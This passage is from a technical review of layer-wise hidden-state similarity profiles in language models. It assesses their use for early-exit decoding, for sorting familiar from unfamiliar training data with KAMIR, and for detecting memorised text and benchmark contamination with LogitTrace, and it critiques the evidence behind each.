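As with centring, the result depends on the reference set. The reference texts should match the test inputs in length, genre, prompt template and final token, and should exclude the test inputs themselves. The deviation can indicate recognition only if it is known how familiar the model is with the reference texts. If they are all famous passages, for example, an equally famous test passage should show no deviation.

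A small gap in average similarity between familiar and unfamiliar texts can still be a useful signal if it is large relative to the spread within each group. Suppose familiar texts average 0.44 at some layer and unfamiliar ones 0.40, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The groups' average similarity profiles would look almost identical on a plot, but the AUROC at that layer would be about 0.92. If the averages differed by only 0.01, the AUROC would be about 0.64.

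The four benchmarks also provide little evidence of how large that gap is. All 400 prompts are exam-style questions from well-known public collections, and Wei and colleagues did not sort them by how familiar they were to each model. Comparing famous passages with newly invented ones might show a wider spread. Averaging over many tokens can also narrow the spread, as can large coordinates that are nearly the same for every input.

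The result makes it unlikely that recognition causes a large change in the profile, at least for text of this kind. But if the whole signal is a difference of 0.04, small errors could easily hide it, such as a change in the last token or in how the software normalises the final state.

### When the prediction stops changing

To identify more concretely when a model has settled early, researchers use the logit lens to read off the top prediction at each layer and find the layer after which it no longer changes. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) calls this a saturation event and credits the definition to Geva and colleagues (2022). If a six-layer model's top predictions are "the", "a", "toy", "ball", "toy" and "toy", the prediction saturates at layer 5. The "toy" at layer 3 doesn't count because "ball" replaced it.

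In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) try to explain saturation through the similarity profile. They argue in two steps that a correct prediction stays in place once the model reaches it.

They first assume that a trained transformer moves each hidden state along a straight line from its starting point to its final value:

h(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) h(0) + (ℓ/L) h(L)

Moving along such a line turns the state steadily towards h(L), so the similarity to the final state rises at every layer. For example, if the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the similarity is 0.32 a quarter of the way along, 0.71 at the halfway point and 0.95 at three quarters. The curve rises here even though every update is the same vector, just as it did in the earlier derivation, where the updates were orthogonal.

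The second step connects similarity to the prediction. The output layer has one weight vector for each possible answer, and an answer's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Jiang and colleagues assume that the last layer shows neural collapse, a pattern found in image classifiers after long training. Under neural collapse, the final states for all inputs with the same answer nearly coincide and point in the same direction as that answer's weight vector. The weight vectors for different answers are spread as far apart as possible.

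Under these conditions, a hidden state that moves towards the final state also moves towards the right answer's weight vector. If the state's length stays the same, the right answer's score rises. Because the weight vectors are spread out symmetrically, all the other scores fall by equal amounts. The right answer's probability therefore increases at every layer, and once it is the highest, it stays the highest.

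The assumptions fit image classifiers much better than language models. Spreading K vectors out in this perfectly symmetrical way takes at least K − 1 dimensions, which is easy with ten kinds of image. The smallest GPT-2 cannot do it exactly, because it has 50,257 possible tokens and only 768 entries in its hidden state. Different texts with the same next word also don't need the same final state, since the model has to represent how likely every other word is.

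Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not follow a straight line exactly and that some inputs will not show a steady rise. The ranks of "road" in the TransformerLens example, for instance, are uneven.

Most of their experiments used image models. A small image classifier had higher similarity and more early saturation on one dataset than on another, which supports a connection between the two. The check on language models was much smaller and compared saturation in two Llama 3 models on the same prompt. They subtracted the average state of all samples before computing similarities, so their curves are not directly comparable with uncentred ones.

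They then trained models to make good predictions from every layer instead of only the last. This made earlier layers more similar to the last one and made saturation occur at an earlier layer, including in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The training objective can therefore change a profile substantially even when the training text is the same.

Early saturation is also weak evidence of recognition. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the 48-layer GPT2-XL tends to settle its first choice of token, then its second, then its third. An untrained copy with random weights showed the same order up to the fourth token, though less consistently. The depth at which a prediction settles can also vary widely within a single text. The trained model predicted "artist" after two different words of the same passage, but the prediction settled at layer 25 after one word and at layer 40 after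 the other.

Some of this variation comes from the kind of word that follows. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced predictions in four models using a logit lens with a learned translation step. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early common-token guesses. An early guess of "the" that happens to be right will look like very early convergence, although the model has barely processed the text.

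Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" generally settled in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In factual answers of several tokens, the first token took the most layers to settle. For example, after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", "New" should take more layers than "York". The profile of a text that stops just before a function word could therefore differ from that of a text that stops just before a name, even if the two texts are equally familiar.

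An unclear input can also make a model settle at a later layer, whether or not it knows the subject. *What do your logits know?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images and counted how often the preferred answer flipped from one layer to the next. Noisier images and less prominent objects caused more flips.

It is less clear whether difficulty has the same effect. Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer mattered to later computation, using increasingly difficult mathematics problems and factual questions with increasing numbers of steps. They found no sign that harder problems relied on deeper layers. Gupta and colleagues, however, conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues studied the layers a whole problem relies on, while Gupta and colleagues studied the layer at which a single word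 becomes the likely choice.

### Early-exit decoding

Engineers used similar measures to save computation long before anyone used similarity profiles to look for recognition. In early-exit decoding, the model stops at an intermediate layer and predicts the next token from that layer if further layers seem unlikely to change the prediction.

Layer-to-final similarity requires the last layer, which the method is meant to avoid computing, so practical systems have to use a substitute. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tested three substitutes in CALM, a system built on a version of T5 with eight decoder layers. They were the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the cosine similarity between the current layer's state and the previous layer's, and a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token would match the final one.

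CALM stops as soon as the chosen measure passes a threshold. Later tokens may still need hidden states from the skipped layers, so it copies the last computed state into those layers. The researchers set the threshold on a separate set of examples to guarantee, with high probability, that the output stays within a chosen distance of the full model's.

To estimate how much time a perfect measure could save, they let the model stop at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. On news summaries, the model then needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality.

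Similarity between layers came nowhere near that. Under a strict limit on changes to the output, the three tasks needed these average numbers of layers:

| Task | Probability gap | Similarity to previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 | 8.00 |
| English–French translation | 3.35 | 7.68 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.65 | 2.00 |

On summaries, the similarity measure saved no computation, and it often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token. A hidden state can change very little at one layer and a lot at later ones, and even a small change can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

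The same idea worked better in Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), *You Need Multiple Exiting*, which applied it to a model that processes both images and text. Their system stops computing when the similarity between neighbouring layers passes a threshold. On a test of whether a sentence matches a picture, it halved the expected computing time, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. But they had trained every decoder layer to produce a usable answer, and they report that performance drops significantly without this training.

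Wei and colleagues ran every layer first so that they could base early exit on each layer's actual similarity to the final layer. They compared token scores and allowed accuracy to fall by up to about five percentage points. On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on average, GPT-OSS-20B could skip 7.3%, and the other four models could skip less than 0.5%. When they used hidden-state similarity on Qwen3-8B, accuracy held up but the model could skip very little. In recent models, then, a hidden state is close enough to the final one to replace it only when hardly any layers remain.

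### Changes between neighbouring layers

Adjacent-layer similarity also gives a curve across depth, but it shows how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next, not how far it is from its final state. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found very high similarity between all neighbouring layers, often close to 1. They attribute this to the fact that a transformer's hidden states tend to point in similar directions.

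Small changes at each layer can add up to a large one. Suppose every layer has a similarity of 0.95 to the one before, and each turns the state in a new direction. After 30 layers, the similarity to the starting state is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. If every layer turned the state in the same direction, five layers would be enough to bring it to a right angle with the starting state. The adjacent-layer curve can therefore be flat and high even when the profile starts low and rises late.

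Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, measured the similarity between adjacent layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three sets of logic problems and GSM8K. Similarity exceeded 0.95 in the later middle layers, between layers 23 and 28 in one case. They call these layers "idle" because the layers seem to add little.

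A layer that barely changes the hidden state's direction can still affect the next word, so calling it idle may be too strong. If the new state has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the old one, its component at right angles to the old state is still 31% of the new state's length. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed, but the prediction for the current token did.

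Larger changes in the last layers may have several causes. Shao and colleagues think the model is turning an abstract answer back into words. When they compared the same question in different languages, the hidden states became more alike towards the middle layers and then less alike near the end. Different questions in one language showed the opposite pattern, as one would expect if the last layers prepare text in a particular language.

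Lad and colleagues propose that the final layers sharpen the prediction by removing obsolete features. They found that MLP updates were longest near the end of all 11 models they plotted, and that neurons which lower the scores of particular tokens become more common there. Both explanations could be right, and neither requires the model to recognise the input.

A third possibility is that the software has normalised only the last state, which can lower the similarity between the last two states even if the last layer changed the state very little.

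## Sorting familiar from unfamiliar text with a trained classifier

KAMIR is the method that most directly treats the similarity profile as a measure of familiarity. Park designed it to choose data for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on examples of a task. Other selection methods often test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. Their results depend on the wording of the prompt, and they work best when each question has one answer that a program can check. A similarity profile needs no questions or answer key, so Park could use it on news summaries as well as exam questions.

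### How KAMIR labels a text

KAMIR is trained on the two collections described earlier. The familiar one covers well-known subjects from before the model's release, and the unfamiliar one covers events, films and scientific papers from after it. Park looked for new subjects that the model could not easily infer from older ones.

The method takes a similarity profile for each passage (at most 300 tokens) at the end of the model's reply, then averages the profiles into one awareness vector per document. A small neural network learns to distinguish the two collections by these vectors, and can then label new text as familiar or unfamiliar.

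The average profiles of the two collections rise and fall similarly across the layers but differ in size. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the model. Park also plotted the individual profiles with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. The two classes overlapped somewhat but formed visible clusters. Such maps can exaggerate or hide the gaps between groups, so the classifier still has to be judged by how many new documents it labels correctly.

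### The fine-tuning test

Park tested the labels by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba that had only been pretrained. Park used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each task, Park trained one copy of the model on examples that KAMIR had labelled familiar, one on examples it had labelled unfamiliar, and one on a random sample of the same size.

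The scores in the table are percentages. For SQuAD, the score is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For TriviaQA, it is the share of answers that match exactly, and for the medical and science tests, it is the share of correct choices.

| Training data (examples) | Test | Before training | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (34,443) | SQuAD 1.1 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 71.3 |
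| SQuAD 1.1 (34,443) | SQuAD 2.0 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (31,800) | TriviaQA | 40.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| KorQuAD 1.1 (21,021) | KorQuAD 1.1 | 68.9 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| MedQA (850) | MedQA | 61.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 |
| MedQA (850) | MedMCQA | 57.2 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| SciQ (3,100) | SciQ | 96.6 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| KorMedMCQA (1,070) | KorMedMCQA | 7.1 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.9 |

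Unfamiliar data did better than familiar data in seven of the eight rows and better than random data in six. The advantage over random data is large only on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Elsewhere it is below one percentage point or negative. On a test of 1,000 questions, half a point is five questions. Park gives one score per condition with no repeated runs, so the small differences could easily be noise.

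Some of the scores are also strange. On SciQ, every kind of fine-tuning made the model worse. On KorMedMCQA, a multiple-choice Korean medical exam, the model scored far below chance before fine-tuning, probably because it didn't answer in the expected format. All three training sets largely fixed that.

The SQuAD result is the hardest to explain. Training on a benchmark's own examples normally raises the score on that benchmark, but training on the familiar examples lowered it by almost ten points, and training on the random ones lowered it slightly. Something else in the training or scoring may have contributed to the gap. For example, F1 penalises extra words, so a model that learned to give longer answers would lose points even if it found the right place in the passage.

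GPT-4o-mini compared summaries from two models at a time. On CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, it preferred the model trained on familiar data in 50.3% of comparisons and the one trained on unfamiliar data in 7.9%, and called the rest ties. It also preferred the model trained on random data by a similar margin. On XLSum, in both English and Korean, more than 80% of comparisons were ties. Park suggests, but does not test, that unfamiliar data makes a model's output more varied, which is a disadvantage on CNN/DailyMail because good summaries there stay close to the article's own sentences.

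### Does the classifier detect familiarity?

Fine-tuning scores are indirect evidence about the labels. The examples labelled unfamiliar could make better training data because they have clearer questions or more varied passages, regardless of how familiar their subjects are to the model.

The direct test would be to hold back some of the labelled documents and measure how accurately the classifier sorts them. Park reports neither this accuracy nor the number of documents in the two collections. Apparently no one has published a replication or a follow-up since the paper came out in September 2025.

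Even good accuracy on held-back documents would not show that the classifier works on the datasets it is used to sort. SQuAD, TriviaQA, SciQ and CNN/DailyMail were all public by 2017, years before Qwen3, so none of their texts would count as unfamiliar under the date rule that defines the two collections. When KAMIR labels some SQuAD passages unfamiliar, it is applying a boundary between old and new subjects to entirely old material. It might be picking out less well-known subjects, but the paper reports no test of this.

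Averaging creates another mismatch. If a document has nine passages whose profiles vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is a third of that of a single profile. A short exam question has only one passage, so its profile will be noisier than those the classifier was trained on, and some questions could be misclassified by chance.

#### Genre and date

The two collections also differ in genre. Only the unfamiliar one includes scientific papers, so a classifier could label those correctly by responding to academic prose. The collections differ in date by design, so their topics, names and sometimes formatting differ too.

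Research on detecting a model's training data has run into the same problem. Many researchers tested their detectors on text from before and after a model's training cutoff, and assumed that the model had seen only the earlier text. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked these test sets with a classifier that uses word counts and no language model. On WikiMIA, a set of excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events, it reached an AUROC of 0.99, mostly by using years such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, it reached 0.94 with the help of formatting differences, such as whether the text used contractions.

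Matching the dates more carefully does not always remove such clues. One set contained Project Gutenberg books with similar original publication years, some of which went online before the model's cutoff and others after it. Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of each book to remove the site's standard notices, and the word counter still scored 0.89. The books that went online later contained less old formatting and fewer offensive words.

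In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that similarly simple methods outperformed the best published detectors on all eight test sets they examined. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in an excerpt fell before 2023 identified 52% of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 43% for the best detector with access to a language model.

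KAMIR's classifier receives only the similarities, so it has no direct access to dates or word counts. These results therefore show how much two such collections can differ, but not whether KAMIR uses the differences. The differences could still affect it indirectly, because the hidden states and the model's reply both depend on the text. Predictions settle at different layers before names than before function words, so a film synopsis and a physics abstract could have different similarity profiles even if both subjects were equally familiar to the model.

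A larger gap in dates can also make a detector look better. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared scientific papers in a model's training data with later papers outside it, and reports an AUROC of 0.723 when the later papers came from August 2020 and 0.795 when they came from June 2023. The model had trained on neither set of later papers, so the improvement cannot come from a difference in exposure to the papers themselves. The case is less clear for KAMIR, since newer papers may also cover less familiar subjects, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of date from that of familiarity.

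Testing on held-out documents does not solve this problem if they come from the same two collections as the training documents. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called memTrace to detect training data from internal signals, including the changes between adjacent layers, attention patterns and the confidence of predictions. They report an average AUROC of 0.85 across several benchmarks, measured on the 20% of examples they held back. But the benchmarks included WikiMIA and BookMIA, where classifiers that use only word counts score above 0.85, so the average does not show how much memTrace learned about exposure.

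#### Higher entropy but lower loss

Park tries to explain the fine-tuning results by comparing the loss and entropy of the two kinds of data. Loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token, averaged over tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all tokens, whichever one is correct:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

A model that knows a text less well should usually be less certain about the next token and give the correct one less probability, so both entropy and loss should be higher for unfamiliar data. In Park's table, entropy is higher for unfamiliar data in all nine datasets, but loss is lower in seven of them, all except MedQA and CNN/DailyMail.

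The entropy result suggests that the labels are not random. If they were, the chance of unfamiliar data having the higher entropy all nine times would be 1 in 512. But the differences are small, between about 0.01 and 0.16, and a more open-ended style of writing could produce them too. Park interprets the lower loss as a sign of stable training and the higher entropy as protection against overconfidence. Neither interpretation explains why a model would predict the correct token better in less familiar text.

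The loss values raise a bigger doubt. They range from 12.5 to 13.9, while the entropies are around 2. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 11.9. Taken at face value, the table shows a model that predicts worse than that. The values may be sums over several batches, or the calculation may contain an error. Until someone recomputes them, the table is weak evidence about what KAMIR's labels mean.

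### Should developers prefer unfamiliar data?

The advice to fine-tune on unfamiliar data also appears to conflict with research on why models give false answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked a model factual questions, using several different prompts for each, and kept the questions it always answered correctly and those it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

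Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format. As it began to learn the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy ended at 96%.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar experiment that replaced known facts of one type with unknown ones, in steps from 5% to 100%. The higher the proportion of unknown facts, the more false answers the model gave. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes weighting each training example according to how well the model knows it. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model became better at saying when it did not know an answer.

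These findings may be compatible with Park's. In SQuAD, the passage contains the answer, so the test mainly measures reading, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested recall of facts learned in pretraining. A model could get better at reading and worse at recall during the same training, and Park did not measure recall.

How much the model forgot also depended on what the new facts resembled. Teaching it facts about invented places with city-like names made it forget facts about real cities. When the invented places had random identifiers instead of names, Kaplan and colleagues found almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Two training sets can therefore be equally new to a model and affect it very differently, so fine-tuning results are a poor way to tell how familiar the data was.

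Hidden states can still be useful for choosing training data. In *Hidden Cartographer*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) pay experts to answer a small set of questions, fine-tune a model on them, and record the probability it gives each correct answer at several points during training. The average of these probabilities is the question's "confidence" and their standard deviation its "variability". They then train a small predictor to estimate both from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, so it can rank questions nobody has answered yet.

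Their ranking favours high confidence and high variability but penalises extreme values of either, so it selects examples that the model can learn with some effort rather than the least familiar ones. In medicine, law and finance, Qin and colleagues achieved higher average accuracy than the other methods with the same budget, fine-tuning on only 10–15% of the data. Their method uses the hidden state itself rather than a similarity profile. Unlike with KAMIR, the researchers can check each estimate against the measured value once the experts have answered the question.

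### Building a fairer labelled set

A fairer test of KAMIR would vary familiarity while keeping genre, date and wording the same. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, comes close to this with a set of names of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group has 300 real names, divided into ten equal bands by Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented names. The real and invented names have similar token counts, and every name within a group appears in the same short question.

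Brzezinka used trained probes, rather than similarity profiles, to measure hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. The probes separated real names from invented ones in all four model families. Within the real names, Brzezinka checked whether the probe scores followed popularity, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.57 for Bielik, a family of Polish models, and never above 0.11 for the Qwen3 models.

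A classifier can thus separate real names from invented ones and still be poor at measuring how well known the real ones are. KAMIR has to distinguish well-known subjects from obscure ones, because real fine-tuning data contains few invented subjects. The low correlation for Qwen3 could also reflect a lack of knowledge, since the largest Qwen3 model answered correctly only 16% of the time even for the most popular names.

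A stronger design keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Brzezinka compared Mistral-NeMo-12B with PLLuM-12B, a version of it trained further on Polish text. The correlation with popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 on the same questions, so genre and date cannot explain the increase.

A researcher could test whether KAMIR responds to familiarity by computing profiles before and after training a model on new subjects, using test documents worded differently from the training ones. Further training can change the profile for every input, so the comparison would also need documents on subjects left out of the training. If only the profiles for the newly taught subjects moved towards the familiar class, that would be good evidence that KAMIR does respond to familiarity.

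Another option is to use models whose training data is public. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection whose creators set aside some documents at random. Meeus and colleagues ran their word counter on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers from the training and held-out parts, and it scored about 0.50, as expected when the two groups do not differ in genre or date.

The random split shows which documents the model trained on, but a held-out article about a famous person is still familiar. To label familiarity, a researcher could take only held-out articles and count how often each subject appears in the training data. Comparing articles about often-mentioned and rarely mentioned people of the same profession would then be fair, because the model trained on none of those articles.

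Filtering the held-out documents can bring back the original problem. Some researchers remove those that share many phrases with the training data, which leaves unusual documents behind. When Meeus and colleagues filtered strictly in this way, the word counter's score on medical papers rose from 0.48 to 0.78.

When a model's training data is secret, comparing documents from just before and just after its cutoff may be the best available option. On scientific papers from one month either side of OpenLLaMA's cutoff, the word counter scored only 0.53. But a month can matter if a topic appears suddenly. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a computer vision conference.

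Cutoff dates are also inexact. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) notes that developers are unlikely to have collected all their data just before the cutoff, so a paper from the month before it may not be in the training set. Moving the cutoff to a more recent year does not help by itself. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) says that an updated version of WikiMIA probably has the same weakness as the original, because its creators changed the dates but not how they chose the articles.

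The test documents should cover different subjects from the training documents. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both parts, their word-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, because some of its success had come from recognising particular authors and characters. A classifier trained on profiles could likewise learn features specific to a few subjects.

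## Detecting memorised text and contaminated benchmark items

When a model has memorised a passage, its prediction of the next word could settle at an earlier layer, because it may only have to retrieve the word instead of working it out. Most tests of this idea use the logit lens to track the model's predictions from layer to layer. They do not measure how similar each layer's hidden state is to the final one, so they are only indirect evidence about the similarity profile.

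### Recalling idioms

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, wanted text that a model could complete only from memory, so they used idioms. Someone who had never heard the phrase might finish "crying over spilt" with "wine" or "water". They dropped idioms shorter than four words and those with an easily guessed last word, such as "boys will be boys", which left 814. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model supplied its last word, which the medium-sized GPT-2 did for 364 of the 814.

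They then tracked the rank and probability of the model's eventual prediction through the layers. For memorised idioms, there were two phases. In the first, the predicted word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. This phase lasted until about layer 20 in the large GPT-2, which has 36 layers. The probability then rose steeply to more than 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for idioms the model got wrong and for short Wikipedia excerpts. The phases were much less distinct in those two groups.

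In the medium-sized GPT-2, the eventual prediction started at a rank of about 6,000 for memorised idioms and about 3,000 for the others, so memorised idioms do not simply converge early. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model can often guess the next word of ordinary text from the last word or two, but has to process an idiom whole. When they disabled parts of the MLPs, the early layers mattered most to the completion, so much of the retrieval seems to happen while the word's probability is still very low.

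Simple classifiers that used these ranks and probabilities identified memorised predictions with 77–85% accuracy, better than classifiers that used only the final output. But comparing memorised idioms with Wikipedia sentences does not separate memory from certainty, because the idioms have one possible ending, which the model got right, whereas a Wikipedia sentence can continue in many ways.

### The same jump at different levels

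Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, made a similar comparison in 20 models from six families, all with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training document and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with those in the document. They counted a sequence as memorised if all 32 matched and as unmemorised if none did.

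In both groups, the token's probability rose gradually through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones. Memorised tokens reached a higher probability, often by more than 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the late jump is mainly a general part of producing output, not a sign of memorisation.

With a fixed probability threshold, a model can appear to settle on a memorised token sooner only because the token's probability is higher at every layer. Suppose a memorised token has probabilities of 0.09, 0.27, 0.63 and 0.90 at the last four layers, and an unmemorised one has 0.03, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.30. The second set is exactly a third of the first, so both curves have the same shape, but the memorised token passes a threshold of 0.2 one layer earlier.

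The similarity profile always ends at 1, so its final value cannot distinguish memorised text from other text. If the two differ mainly in how probable their tokens become, the profile may not show the difference.

The kind of text may also explain some of the gap. About three-quarters of the sequences that the Pythia models had memorised were code or other text with strict rules, compared with 40% of those memorised by the largest OLMo 2 model. A model can predict parts of a program even if the program was not in its training data.

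A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gave a clearer sign that the model processes memorised text differently. They added random noise after the first layer and compared the model's internal vectors with those from a run without noise. The vectors from the two runs usually became more similar again in later layers, but less so for memorised sequences. This method compares two runs at the same layer, which a similarity profile does not do.

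### How LogitTrace works

Contamination matters in practice because a model that has seen an exam question may answer it without being able to solve others like it. *LogitTrace*, by Zirui He and colleagues, describes a contamination detector for mathematics questions with numerical answers.

The detector takes the hidden state at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. At each layer, it passes this state through the output layer to get a probability for every token. It then adds up the probabilities of the tokens for each digit and divides by the total for all ten digits:

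p(ℓ, d) = P(ℓ, d) / (P(ℓ, 0) + … + P(ℓ, 9))

Here P(ℓ, d) is the total probability of the tokens for digit d at layer ℓ. Suppose that at some layer the tokens for 7 have a probability of 0.02, those for 1 and 3 have 0.01 each, and those for the other digits have zero. The shares are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, although the model gives 96% of its probability to non-digit tokens.

The largest share (0.5 in the example) and the entropy (1.04) describe how concentrated the shares are. The entropy is 0 if one digit has everything and 2.30 if all ten have equal shares. These two numbers and the ten shares make 12 numbers per layer. Adding the change in each one since the previous layer makes 24, which the researchers call channels.

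For each question, the program standardises each channel across the model's layers. A small convolutional neural network then uses patterns in groups of neighbouring layers to classify the question as contaminated or clean.

LogitTrace compares predictions rather than raw hidden-state vectors. Two hidden states can point in different directions and still give the same digit shares. Success with this method would therefore not show that a similarity profile can detect contamination.

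The standardisation also removes differences in level, so the two example curves above would become identical. If the pattern that Chen and colleagues found also holds for the digits of an answer, little signal should remain for the detector to use.

### Detection rates and false alarms

It separated the two groups very well. The researchers tested it on four models, using the original questions and three altered versions written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC for each.

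| Model | Original | Rephrased | Small edits | French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.865 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.927 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, LogitTrace caught 95.6% of contaminated questions in their original wording and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. On rephrased questions, it caught 63.1% and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones, while checking whether the model could complete the question word for word caught 16.7%. After translation, LogitTrace caught 20.0%, because most contaminated questions scored below the cut-off, although they still tended to score higher than clean ones (AUROC 0.837).

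On Qwen-3-8B, the detector did better on all three altered versions than on the originals. This is puzzling, because a signal that came from memory of the exact wording should weaken when the wording changes.

The results may also somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers kept the version with the best AUROC on their validation questions and describe no separate test set.

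The detector's false-alarm rate is 2.2%, but the share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common contamination is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rephrased questions are contaminated. The detector catches about 63 of the 100 contaminated questions and wrongly flags about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 22% of its 281 flags are correct. If half the questions were contaminated, about 97% of its flags would be correct.

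*LogitTrace* reports that 98.3% of the flags were correct for this model and version. Its detection and false-alarm rates imply that the test contained about two contaminated questions for every clean one, so the percentage would be lower on a mostly clean benchmark.

### What the labels measure

Nobody outside the companies knows which questions these four models saw in training, so the researchers had to infer which were contaminated. They drew candidates from MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, and from the 1983–2024 papers of AIME, an American school competition. They kept a question only if the model, given part of its text, reproduced the rest exactly. The clean questions came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench.

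In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of completion test on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly after seeing 80% or 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
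| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen reproduced the last 40% of more than half the problems in MATH-500, which is strong evidence that it had seen them. The 80% test gives much weaker evidence. Both models came out before AIME 2025 but still completed some of its questions, probably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. In *LogitTrace*, the same completion rule flagged between 8.7% and 14.4% of the clean questions, depending on the model.

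The same problem arises outside mathematics. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) examined training passages that Pythia models could reproduce exactly, and found that the models could guess a significant proportion of them from the prompt, for instance because the text repeated itself. Attention patterns differed between guessed and recalled passages, and the guessed ones depended more on lower layers. A signal in the early layers on "memorised" text might therefore come from the predictable passages.

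The labels look especially doubtful for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues found hardly any exact completions once they hid 40% of the text, but LogitTrace still reached an AUROC of 0.958 on this model. If many of Llama's "contaminated" questions simply have predictable endings, the detector must be separating the groups by something other than memorisation.

The detector may be identifying which benchmark an item comes from. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, while answers to Minerva Math's university science problems are often decimals or formulas. A detector that uses the model's predictions for the first digit could pick up such differences, as well as differences in difficulty.

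Minerva Math, from 2022, also predates all the models, although *LogitTrace* counts it as clean and describes all the clean benchmarks as newer than the models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the same questions as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

*LogitTrace* does not report how well a simple word counter would separate the two groups. Comparing the MATH-500 questions that the model could complete with those it could not would at least keep the benchmark the same.

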